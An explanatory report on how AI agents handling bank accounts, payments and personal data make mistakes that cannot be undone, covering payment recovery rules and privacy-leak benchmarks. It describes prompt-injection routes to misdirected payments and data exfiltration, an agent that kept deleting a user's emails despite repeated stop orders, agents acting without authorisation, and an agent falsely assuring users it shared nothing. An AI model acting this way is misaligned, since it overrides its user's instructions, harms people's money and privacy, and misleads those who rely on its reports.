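# Irreversible harms from errors by AI assistants handling financial and personal data

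## What makes an AI assistant's mistake irreversible?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language-model system that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. It uses tools, a browser or accounts that the user has connected, and can check a bank balance, order groceries, send an email or delete a folder of old files. Assistants make mistakes at all of these tasks, and how foolish a mistake is often has little to do with whether it can be undone. Many mistakes can be fixed in minutes, but others cost someone money permanently or leave private information with people who should not have it.

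In October 2026, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that AI agents were accessing US bank accounts without any vetting by the banks. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, nobody had yet shown that customers had lost money this way. The banks were worried about what the agents could do once they had access, which depends on the underlying technical infrastructure.

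### How a request becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes how a developer's application turns that text into action. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool takes. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as "send_email" with a recipient and a body. The application runs the tool's code and sends the result back to the model, which then either answers the user or issues another call, for as many rounds as the task requires.

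A wrong payee is just text in a message until the application runs the code, so any check or delay has to come before then to help. The guide's example tools include one for looking up account details and one for issuing refunds. Calls to both have the same format, which doesn't distinguish the dangerous call from the other.

An assistant usually takes many actions to carry out a single request. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early assistant that operated a web browser, separated the user's "tasks" from the model's "actions" and graded both tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, buying shoes is one task that involves searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase, and only the purchase is hard to reverse. It therefore makes more sense to judge reversibility for each action than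 for the whole task.

### Read-only access, write access, and how the assistant gets either

Read-only access lets an assistant see data such as balances and transactions, while write access lets it pay, transfer, send, edit or delete. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that David Sacks, the White House AI czar, made this distinction in response to an Axios story. With read-only access, an agent could tell a customer that she spends too much on eating out, but it could not buy anything for her. Sacks called full write access with the user's own credentials "a different risk category".

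The kind of access an assistant gets depends largely on how the customer connects it. The crude way is to hand over the bank username and password, which lets the assistant log in as the customer and do more or less anything the customer can do there. Budgeting apps worked this way for years, a practice known as "screen scraping". When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, issued its data-sharing rule in October 2024, it described the practice as giving third parties the means to access data "indiscriminately". A customer who wants only a monthly spending summary has still given the assistant the power to empty the account, and the only safeguards are the wording of the request and how the assistant interprets it.

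Open banking gives an assistant narrower access to a customer's data. The Government of Canada's *Consumer-driven banking in Canada* explains that the customer chooses what information to share, with whom and for how long. Her bank releases only that information by issuing a token, a digital key that opens a specific set of data. The token does not contain her login details, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Open Banking, APIs, and Liability Issues* (2019) points out. Each outside company gets its own token, which the customer can delete or set to expire through the bank's website, according to American Banker's *Why a clear answer to the data-sharing debate remains elusive*. If an assistant with a read-only token misunderstands its task and tries to make a payment, the bank blocks it because the token does not permit payments.

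Tokens also have weaknesses. A token allows whatever access the customer approves, which could be read-only access to transaction history, the example in Stripe's *Screen scraping vs. APIs*, or something broader. Deleting a token stops future access but doesn't recover data that someone has already copied. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Aggregators* describes an arrangement in which customers still share their passwords with a small number of intermediary firms. The American rules are also unsettled. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* reports that the CFPB is rewriting its 2024 rule.

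### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

In this report, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or if undoing it would involve expense, effort, delay or a risk of failure that matters to the person harmed. A transfer counts as irreversible, for example, if the customer would have to spend three weeks calling the bank and still might not get the money back.

Recent technical work also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. The paper counts an action as exactly restorable only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the person acting can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action can have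 an undo button and still fail these conditions. Four variables cover most of what such schemes measure and are easier to apply to a bank account or an inbox.

The first question is whether the mistake can be undone at all. Some actions have an exact inverse, such as moving a file back to its old folder. Others can only be followed by a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a payment. Some have neither. Even for the same mistake, the answer can depend on details that no user would think to check. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but was gone in Safari, while text in an unsaved rich-text editor was gone in all three.

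Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on the recovery window, the time during which someone can still cancel or recall the action or restore what it changed. *POLAR* (2026), a method for blocking risky tool calls, scores each step between 0 and 1 for reversibility. If an action can be reversed only within a time limit, it keeps its score until the limit passes, after which the score drops to 0. An action can therefore become irreversible just because time passes. In OpenAI's tests of Operator, one error was a medication reminder with the wrong date. Correcting the date takes seconds, but this doesn't help once the day of the dose has passed.

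Reversibility also depends on what is lost in undoing a mistake. *POLAR* scores an exact inverse at w, a weight attached to the tool's description, and a compensating action at w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects what the compensation fails to restore. With w at 1 and a loss of 0.2, the compensating action scores 0.8. Undoing a mistake can also damage other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases in which an assistant edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate edit. Restoring the copy saved before the assistant's edit worked perfectly, but it erased the later edit every time. A more careful merge kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but aborted when they touched the same line. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work is likely to be at risk when it is undone.

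Last, undoing a mistake may depend on another person's goodwill. People forget this factor most easily, because the action looks reversible in principle. A shop with a returns policy must take the shoes back, but a stranger who receives a private email has not promised to delete it. Waghmare and Sufi class actions as "hard to recover" when recovery needs a human or an outside process, for much the same reason.

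None of the four variables measures the quality of the language model. *Revisable by Design* (2026) shows this formally for the case where a new instruction arrives partway through a task and conflicts with steps already taken. If ρ is a task's reversibility ratio, roughly the share of its actions that need no undoing or have an exact inverse, then a run of n actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n that cannot be undone without some penalty. At a ρ of 0.9, a run of 50 actions averages at least five. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but each one is as hard to undo as before. Only changing the tools makes mistakes easier to undo, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving the irreversible steps until the end.

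Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 real tools. Of the 203 that changed something, they classed 115, more than half, as irreversible. This figure is uncertain because they drafted the ratings with AI help, and when one of them re-rated 148 tools, also with AI help, he matched the draft on only 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo and six as easier, so if the draft is wrong, it may well understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

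### Four mistakes compared

| Mistake | Does an undo exist? | Recovery window | Cost of undoing | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item in an online basket | Yes, an exact one | Until checkout | A few seconds | Nobody's |
| Wrong shoes bought | A compensating one: cancellation, or return and refund | Until dispatch, then the shop's returns period | Time, perhaps postage, money tied up meanwhile | The shop's, usually under a stated policy |
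| Email to the wrong person | None once the recipient has read it | Seconds if the mail service delays sending, otherwise none | No payment restores secrecy | The recipient's, as pure goodwill |
| Transfer to the wrong account | Sometimes: a recall or a return payment | Depends on the payment system | Anything from a phone call to the whole sum | The banks', and often the recipient's |

The same error, such as a misread size, may lead an assistant to put the wrong shoes in a basket or to buy them. The purchase takes one more tool call, which is a good argument for putting checks there and not on browsing. OpenAI did require safeguards at the purchase step.

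The email is the least reversible of the four. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion doesn't change what the recipient now knows. Irreversible mistakes still vary in severity. A lunch invitation sent to the wrong person is harmless, but attaching a tax return makes the same mistake serious.

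The transfer is more reversible than the email in the sense that money is replaceable, so a full and prompt return leaves the customer about where she started. But she cannot get the money back on her own. The recipient may have spent it or may not answer, and payment rules determine whether anyone can make him return it. OpenAI uses a large sum sent to the wrong party as its example of a severe model mistake, and a typo in a sent email as its example of a mild one.

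### Three causes of the same loss

Suppose an assistant sends a stranger $900 meant for a landlord. The assistant may have picked the wrong J. Martin from the list of saved payees. It may have followed text that a third party planted in an email announcing new account details. Text in an email, web page or file that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. Or the user may have named the wrong person, and noticed an hour after the assistant did as she asked. In all three cases the money is gone, and the bank's record of the transfer may look the same.

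OpenAI's system card similarly distinguishes cases where the model, the website or the user is "misaligned". Its user category covers people who ask for something harmful, such as restricted chemicals, and the remedy is refusal. An instruction that the user later regrets is different, because it was legitimate when she gave it.

An assistant's mistakes are hard to separate from attacks and user errors. The system card lists prompt injection as its own class and later describes it as a category of model mistake, which is reasonable because an assistant that obeys a stranger's email has made a mistake. When instructions are vague, it can be unclear whether the assistant or the user erred, as when a user says "clear out my old subscriptions" and loses one she wanted. Outsiders have even more trouble telling these cases apart. Mills told CBS News that the agents in bank accounts were largely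 following their users' instructions, but that some appeared to act without authorisation. In one example, an agent phoned a bank with a complaint that the account holder knew nothing about. Banks are struggling to tell authorised agents from rogue ones, according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514*.

The discussion below is mainly about the assistant's own mistakes. It also covers manipulation and regret where a safeguard or liability rule has to deal with all three.

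### Permanent harm from an assistant that can only read

An assistant without write access cannot make a wrong transfer or purchase, but it can still give a wrong answer that leads the user to make one. For example, an assistant might report that $2,400 is available and overlook a pending mortgage payment of $1,900. The reassured user then sends $1,500 to someone selling a car, and the mortgage payment fails. The assistant only read data, and the user took the irreversible action, so no restriction on the assistant's permissions would have prevented it.

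The data can also leak. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post from the project behind a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools, discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can read a planted instruction, look up the private data and send it out. According to the post, the risk of a tool such as email search therefore depends on what else the assistant can use in the same session. For example, a read-only bank token stops an assistant from moving a customer's money, but her transaction history could still be sent out through a different tool.

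It also matters who declares a tool read-only. When a bank issues a token that cannot make payments, the bank enforces that limit. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's author can label it read-only, but the label is only a hint and nothing enforces it. According to the post, a server labeled read-only can still delete files. Even an honest label may mislead. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings class ten tools labeled read-only as irreversible.

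Fetching a web page is a read, but it can leak private data because the address the assistant requests may carry that data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded sessions of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and looked at 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the action responsible. A rule that paused the assistant only before write actions would have caught 18 and let the other 11 through. A rule that also treated web fetches as a possible way for data to leave, once the assistant had read data, would have caught all 29. The sample is small and selective.

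## Which mistaken payments can be recovered, and how quickly must someone act?

Suppose again that an assistant sends $900 of a customer's rent to the wrong J. Martin. Whether she gets it back depends mostly on the payment method, which the assistant may have picked because the website offered it first. She has weeks or months to dispute a card payment but no time to dispute a cryptocurrency transfer. With most bank transfers, her bank can ask for the money back but cannot force its return.

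### Card payments

When an assistant submits card details, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves it and sets the money aside. The shop collects the money later, often when it ships the goods, and the banks settle within a few days. The shop can void the payment until it collects the money, but after that it has to issue a refund.

If the shop refuses, the customer can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment unless the shop successfully contests it. Visa and Mastercard allow about 120 days for most disputes. US law separately gives credit card holders 60 days to dispute a billing error, counted from the first statement that shows it.

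The usual grounds for disputing a card charge are that the customer did not authorise it, that the amount was wrong or charged twice, or that the goods never arrived or did not match their description. If the assistant ordered the wrong size and the shop delivered exactly that, none of these applies, so the customer has to rely on the returns policy. Cards therefore protect customers better against a shop's mistakes than against an assistant's. Chase has warned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Whether an assistant's mistaken purchase counts as authorised is a question of legal liability.

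### US bank debits and credits (ACH)

The Automated Clearing House, or ACH, handles American payroll, bill payments and many transfers between accounts. In an ACH credit, the payer sends money to the payee, while in an ACH debit, the payee withdraws it from the payer's account. The originating bank collects payments into a file, an operator sorts them and passes them on, and the banks settle the same day or within a couple of banking days. A customer who notices a mistake before her bank sends the file can often cancel the payment.

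After an ACH payment settles, the main remedy is a reversal, which whoever originated the payment, or their bank, must start. *Reversals and Enforcement*, from Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, requires the reversal to reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists the permitted reasons: a duplicate payment, the wrong account, the wrong amount, a debit that went through too early or a credit that went through too late. These cover many of the mistakes an assistant might make, such as paying twice because the first attempt appeared to fail. They don't cover a credit sent too early, such as rent that an assistant pays a week ahead, or a payment that was made exactly as the customer asked but that she now regrets.

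A valid reversal can still fail because, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank has no obligation to process it and may return it for insufficient funds. If J. Martin has emptied his account by the third day, the reversal may fail even though two days of the window remain. He can also challenge a reversal that lacked a permitted reason, and his bank then has about 60 days to send it back.

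The customer's bank can instead ask the receiving bank to return the payment, for any reason. Nacha's *Risk Management Topic* explains that the receiving bank may refuse but, since April 2025, must answer within ten banking days. If the receiving bank complies, the requesting bank must cover any resulting loss, so it has reason to be selective about whose mistakes it pursues.

### Wire transfers

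Fedwire settles each payment individually and immediately, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire Funds Service*. The customer's bank sends a payment order to a Federal Reserve Bank, which debits the sending bank's account and credits the receiving bank's. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, payment happens when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank or sends it the order, whichever comes first, and is "final and irrevocable when made". The best chance to stop a mistaken wire is therefore before the customer's bank sends the order.

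After a mistaken payment, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, and the sender may be able to sue the recipient under the law of mistake and restitution. A lawsuit can be slow even for a bank with excellent lawyers. Citibank spent about two years in litigation over its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders.

US rules also generally let consumers who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying, provided the recipient has not yet collected the money or received it in an account. According to the Federal Reserve commentary, the customer's bank must refund a customer who uses this right, even if it cannot reverse its own Fedwire order.

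### Instant payments

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, runs at all hours. The sending bank submits the payment, the service checks it, and the receiving bank accepts or rejects it. If the receiving bank accepts, the money moves within seconds and the recipient can normally spend it at once. The receiving bank can accept a payment without posting it to the customer's account while it investigates, but a misdirected rent payment may look ordinary and give the bank no reason to do so.

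The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) set out how a bank can ask for a payment to be returned. The sending bank should ask within 60 calendar days of settlement, though this limit does not apply to fraud reports. The receiving bank can agree, refuse, return part of the money or say it needs to investigate. It should give a first answer by midnight Eastern time on the next business day and finish any investigation within ten business days. These response times are strong recommendations and don't oblige the receiving bank to return anything.

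The payments go through on weekends, but the deadline for a bank to reply to a return request counts only business days. If the assistant sends the $900 at 9 p.m. on a Friday and the customer's bank asks for it back an hour later, J. Martin's bank has until midnight on Monday to reply, but he can spend the money on Friday night.

RTP, the instant network run by The Clearing House, works in much the same way. The sender cannot revoke a payment, and the receiving bank can refuse a request to return it. Britain's Faster Payments are also final, but British banks follow a common procedure for mistakes. The customer's bank should contact the other bank within two working days of her reporting the mistake, and if the recipient does not dispute the claim, she should have the money back within 20 working days. If he disputes it, she may have to sue. Her bank must make reasonable efforts to recover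 the payment. If these fail and she asks in writing, it must give her the relevant information it has for claiming repayment.

### Cryptocurrency

An assistant sends cryptocurrency through wallet software, which signs the transfer with a private key and broadcasts it to a network of computers that add it to a shared ledger. This takes seconds on Solana and about an hour on Bitcoin, if the recipient waits for the usual six confirmations. There is no receiving bank to ask for a recall. The issuers of some tokens, including the largest dollar-backed ones, can freeze them, but they do this mainly in cases of crime or under legal orders. Otherwise, the sender depends on the recipient to return the money.

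| Payment method | When it becomes final | Who can try to undo it, and on what grounds | Time limit | Can the other side refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Settles in days, but stays open to dispute | The customer, through her bank: unauthorised, wrong amount, duplicate, undelivered or not as described | About 120 days for most disputes; 60 days from the statement under US credit card law | The shop can contest it |
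| ACH reversal | At settlement, unless reversed | The originator or its bank: duplicate, wrong account, wrong amount, some wrong dates | Five banking days after settlement | Yes |
| ACH request for return | As above | The payer's bank, for any reason | Answer due within ten banking days | Yes |
| Fedwire | On credit to the receiving bank, or when the order reaches it if sooner | The payer's bank, by request; after that, a court claim | No right of recall | Yes, unless a court orders repayment |
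| US consumer transfer abroad | Depends on the network used | The customer, for any reason | Generally 30 minutes, if the recipient does not yet have the money | No |
| FedNow | Within seconds | The payer's bank, by request | Ask within 60 days; first answer by the next business day | Yes |
| RTP | Within seconds | The payer's bank, by request | No right of recall | Yes |
| UK Faster Payments | Usually within seconds | The payer's bank, for a mistaken payment | Bank acts within two working days; undisputed money back within 20 | The recipient can dispute it |
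| Cryptocurrency | Seconds to about an hour | The recipient, as goodwill | None | Yes |

Customers have less time to recover a bank transfer than the official deadlines suggest. Having sixty days to ask for a return is of little use if the recipient withdraws the money in the first hour. Customers should call their bank as soon as they notice the mistake, whichever row of the table applies.

### Why the right number with the wrong name still works

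A payment order usually contains both a name and an account number. The law explained in the Federal Reserve commentary lets the receiving bank rely on the number alone, even if the order names someone else, as long as the bank doesn't know that the two conflict, which it won't if it never compares them. This makes automated processing easier, because an account has one number but its owner's name may appear with initials, a maiden name or a typo. The rule has an exception for customers who had no notice that the bank might rely on the number, but account agreements commonly give that notice.

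If an assistant copies one digit of an account number wrongly and the result matches another real account, the payment can go through even though it names the landlord as the recipient.

Payee-name checks can catch a misdirected payment before the money leaves. Under Britain's Confirmation of Payee, introduced in 2020, the payer's bank sends the name and account details to the payee's bank, which reports a match, a close match, no match, or that it could not check. The European Union has required a similar check from euro-area banks since October 2025. Checks in the United States are less consistent. Nacha requires businesses to screen for fraud when customers authorise ACH debits online, and the account checks it accepts include test entries and micro-deposits, which are tiny payments whose amounts the customer reports back. A test entry can show that an account exists but not who owns it,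 and neither check helps a customer who sends money to the wrong person.

Name checks are good at catching a mistyped account number, but they don't catch a payment to the wrong J. Martin, because his name and number match. They catch only some prompt injection attacks. If a planted email gives the landlord's name with a thief's account number, the check should fail. If the email claims that rent now goes to a new management company, and the thief holds an account in that company's name, the check passes. Payers can also generally continue after a warning. When an assistant is filling in the payment page, it sees the warning first, and the customer may never see it.

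### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger who had asked for about $300. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents, and given it an account on X. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he also gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency, and told it to turn that into $1 million.

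Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. When people begged from the agent online, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent them the tokens and posted a cutting remark about them.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the loss to a crash. A tool name in the agent's conversation history exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request that included that history. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before condensing a long conversation. But condensing also required a successful request to the model, so it failed and nothing was saved. Pash had to start a new session.

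The agent's files on disk survived, including the description of its personality, but it lost its knowledge of the wallet because it had never written down that it already held some 52 million tokens. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it worked out its routine of buying tokens and giving them away, but not its balance.

On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, roughly $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all.

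The agent's mistake was about how many tokens it already owned, but other causes have been proposed. Pash at first suspected prompt injection. HodlFM (2026) reported an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the decimal places wrong, sending 52.439 million. The post-mortem doesn't support this, and it would be a large coincidence for a thousandfold error to match the wallet's whole balance. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request, but the agent had understood the request well enough to buy roughly the right amount.

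Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $550,000, partly because they measure different things. The agent's own post, which ForkLog (2026) quotes, put the loss at "a quarter million dollars". SolanaFloor and HodlFM give about $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. The Ukrainian site ITC.ua gives about $250,000 at the time of sending and $442,000 at a later peak (*Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*).

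ITC.ua's account seems more likely. HodlFM also reports that the token later rose from $0.0038 to about $0.011. At the lower price, 52.4 million tokens were worth about $199,000. They would have been worth $441,000 at a price of about $0.0084. This isn't conclusive, because the price was moving quickly. SolanaFloor valued the same tokens at almost $550,000 when it published.

All of these figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which assumes that someone could sell 5% of the supply without lowering the price. The price fell as the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes, and he received around $40,000. That is probably the best estimate of what the tokens would have fetched in a quick sale, though selling them more slowly might have brought in more.

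Pash still came out ahead, because the publicity brought in trading fees and the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. But Pash did not recover any of the tokens, and someone whose assistant makes the same mistake with a savings account is unlikely to make up the loss through publicity. If the payment had been an ACH transfer, the wrong amount would have been a ground for reversal, but a recipient who cashed out in 15 minutes would probably still have taken the money before the bank could act.

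### Losses that a refund does not repair

Suppose J. Martin is honest and the $900 comes back after ten banking days. The customer had $1,000 in her account before the mistake, so she spent two weeks with $100. When a $140 electricity bill arrived, her bank could pay it and perhaps charge an overdraft fee, or reject it and leave her with a late fee from the electricity company. She also could not pay her landlord until the money returned, so she may owe him a late charge. Getting the $900 back does not cancel these fees, although a sympathetic bank or landlord may waive them.

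The US tax authority, the IRS, generally charges half a percent of the unpaid tax for each month a payment is late, plus interest, so a month's delay on $900 costs about $4.50 before interest. Missing an instalment under an agreed payment plan is more serious, because the IRS can end the plan.

Damage to a credit file lasts longer. American lenders generally report a payment as late once it is 30 days overdue, and the mark can stay for seven years. If the assistant sends a credit card payment to the wrong account and the customer notices the next day, she probably has time to find the money elsewhere and pay the card. If she finds out from her next monthly statement, the payment may already be close to 30 days overdue. She can dispute false entries in her file, but this one is accurate because the lender did not get its money on time, so removing it depends on the lender's goodwill.

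Customers usually cannot pass such costs on to the bank. According to the Federal Reserve commentary, even a bank that fails to carry out a wire it expressly agreed to execute owes only expenses and interest, unless it also agreed in writing to cover further losses caused by the failure.

A mistaken sale of shares can cost a customer money even if she corrects it the next morning. If an assistant sells 100 shares at $40 and she buys them back at $43, she has the same number of shares and $300 less. She may also owe tax on any gain from the sale, even though she bought the shares back. US exchanges can cancel trades as "clearly erroneous" if the price was far from the market price, but this sale went through at the market price and would not qualify.

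## Why is lost or disclosed personal data so hard to restore?

Personal data, unlike money, often cannot be replaced. The chance of recovery depends on whether the assistant disclosed the data to someone who should not have it, deleted it, or corrupted it by changing a record without anyone noticing. A backup can repair a deletion, but it cannot undo a disclosure, and it helps with corruption only if someone finds the error while a correct copy still exists.

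### Disclosure

A stranger who receives a misdirected email may not be able to delete every copy, even if he is willing to. If the assistant sends him the customer's tax return, copies will soon be in his inbox, on his phone and probably in his email provider's backups, and the customer cannot check that they are gone. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people require organisations to erase their data in some circumstances, but it may not help her against the stranger because it does not apply to a private person's purely personal activities.

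Someone whose data has leaked can sometimes make it useless to a thief. They can easily change a password, and their bank can cancel a card and issue a new number, although neither step undoes what a thief has already done. Replacing a bank account number takes more work, because they have to give the new one to their employer and everyone who bills them. They cannot change their medical history or date of birth. Companies often use dates of birth to check who is calling, so a leaked one stays useful to a fraudster for the rest of the person's life. They cannot change a fingerprint either, though they can stop using it to unlock things.

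Lists of sensitive data don't always separate data that can be revoked after disclosure from data that can't. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), which tests how much personal data web agents give away, puts an API key in the same category as a divorce or an illness. An API key is a code that gives software access to an account, and its owner can usually revoke it in minutes.

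### True facts in the wrong setting

A disclosure can do harm even when the information is true and reaches the right recipient. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. People share information in a setting, such as a doctor's surgery, that has norms about where the information may go next. Passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy. Whether a disclosure breaks them depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender got it.

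Imagine that a customer asks her AI assistant to apply for a bank loan. The assistant can read her email and remembers their earlier conversations. The application requires her to explain any recent gap in her earnings, and the assistant writes, "Eight weeks of unpaid leave for treatment for severe depression." This is true and explains the gap, but she told her doctor about the depression in confidence, and she told the assistant only so that it could draft a claim to her health insurer, which needed the diagnosis. The loan officer needed to know that she was back at work on the same salary, so "Eight weeks of unpaid leave, now ended" would have been enough.

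The diagnosis is now in the bank's file. If the bank turns her down, she may never find out whether it mattered.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) lists medical history in a loan application and an inheritance dispute in a visa application as examples of inappropriate disclosure. A filter that removed every diagnosis from outgoing messages would prevent the mistake in the loan application, but it would also ruin an insurance claim that depends on one, so the assistant has to work out what each recipient needs.

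### How often assistants share too much

Researchers have measured such disclosures using invented people and ordinary tasks, with nobody trying to trick the assistant. Zharmagambetov and colleagues gave agents 246 tasks on working replicas of Reddit, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers work together. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that contained the information the agent needed and some sensitive information it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment. The chat also mentioned that Rachel would soon be away, and the agent included this in its comment.

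A second model checked each of the agent's actions for leaks. With the standard set-up, most agents leaked data in 12% to 46% of tasks. Models looked better when researchers only asked them whether sharing a fact would be appropriate. An assistant can therefore give a sensible answer about whether to share a fact and still post it.

The disclosure rate for a single task understates the risk to someone who uses an assistant every day, because disclosures can't be taken back and so accumulate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured this accumulation using ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as health, money and relationships. Each person had about 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord. For each task, the model received all the person's facts as memories and wrote a message to the recipient. GPT-5 had labelled beforehand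 which facts each task required and which were inappropriate to share, from the point of view of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The study counted only the labels on which all three agreed.

One measure of disclosure is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in any one message, its chance of revealing that fact at least once in n independent messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p is only 0.1%, the chance is about 18% after 200 messages.

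GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. With five attempts, the other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also shared only 44% of the facts that the tasks required, the lowest share of any model, which makes its low rate less impressive. GPT-5 often found the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the unnecessary ones.

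These numbers have limitations. GPT-5 both wrote the labels and took the test, which may have helped it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published data because much of it is unlabelled, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of those labels are presumably missing on purpose, because the researchers set aside the disputed cases. Training can also lower the rates. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a new method cut a small model's rate on the same test from about 26% to under 5%.

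*AgentDAM* and *CIMemories* also report different results from telling a model to protect the user's privacy. In *AgentDAM*, an instruction to reason about privacy first reduced leaks considerably, with little effect on task performance. In *CIMemories*, models given privacy instructions tended to share everything or nothing. This is probably because an *AgentDAM* task has little to withhold, while a *CIMemories* profile has more than a hundred facts that might be essential for one task and inappropriate for the next.

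Newer models still leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on 936 tasks and measured how often they completed the task and how often they leaked such information.

| Agent software | Model | Tasks completed, first run | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
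| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |

The agents completed nearly all the tasks, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the leaks. The software around the model also affected how often it leaked data. Opus 5 did so in about a third of tasks in Claude Code but well over two-fifths in OpenClaw, a difference too large to be due to chance.

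*AgentDAM* planted sensitive information in every task, and most real errands offer fewer opportunities to leak it, so the table does not show that assistants leak something in a third of everything they do. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a similar test of agents that operate a computer, warns that its leakage rates do not estimate real-world harm, because its scenarios are deliberately demanding and norms about sharing vary between cultures and users. The higher figures in the table also do not show that agents have got worse since *AgentDAM*, because the tasks are different.

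Agents can also disclose a fact without writing it anywhere. *AgentTell* (2026) examined what browser agents reveal through the pages they open. For instance, an agent that picks one congregation's registration page reveals the user's religion to the website. In one test, Claude opened the guide for Premium subscribers and then assured the user that it had not shared the name of her plan, although the site had logged the request for that page. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent ended by explicitly assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. A user who believes the assurance has no reason to change a password or warn anyone.

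### Deletion

Deleted data is recoverable if another copy exists that the deletion did not reach. Many apparent backups are deleted along with the original. When an assistant deletes photos from a synced folder on a laptop, they usually disappear from the phone too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, including the duplicates kept in another region. The fund's data survived in a backup held by a different company.

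In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an OpenClaw agent on her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation, the same process that failed before the Lobstar Wilde transfer. This time the process worked, but it dropped her instruction to wait.

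Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. The agent issued a command to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except emails on a list to keep. At 6 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and its commands included a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it.

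She said that before the episode she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But she called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026).

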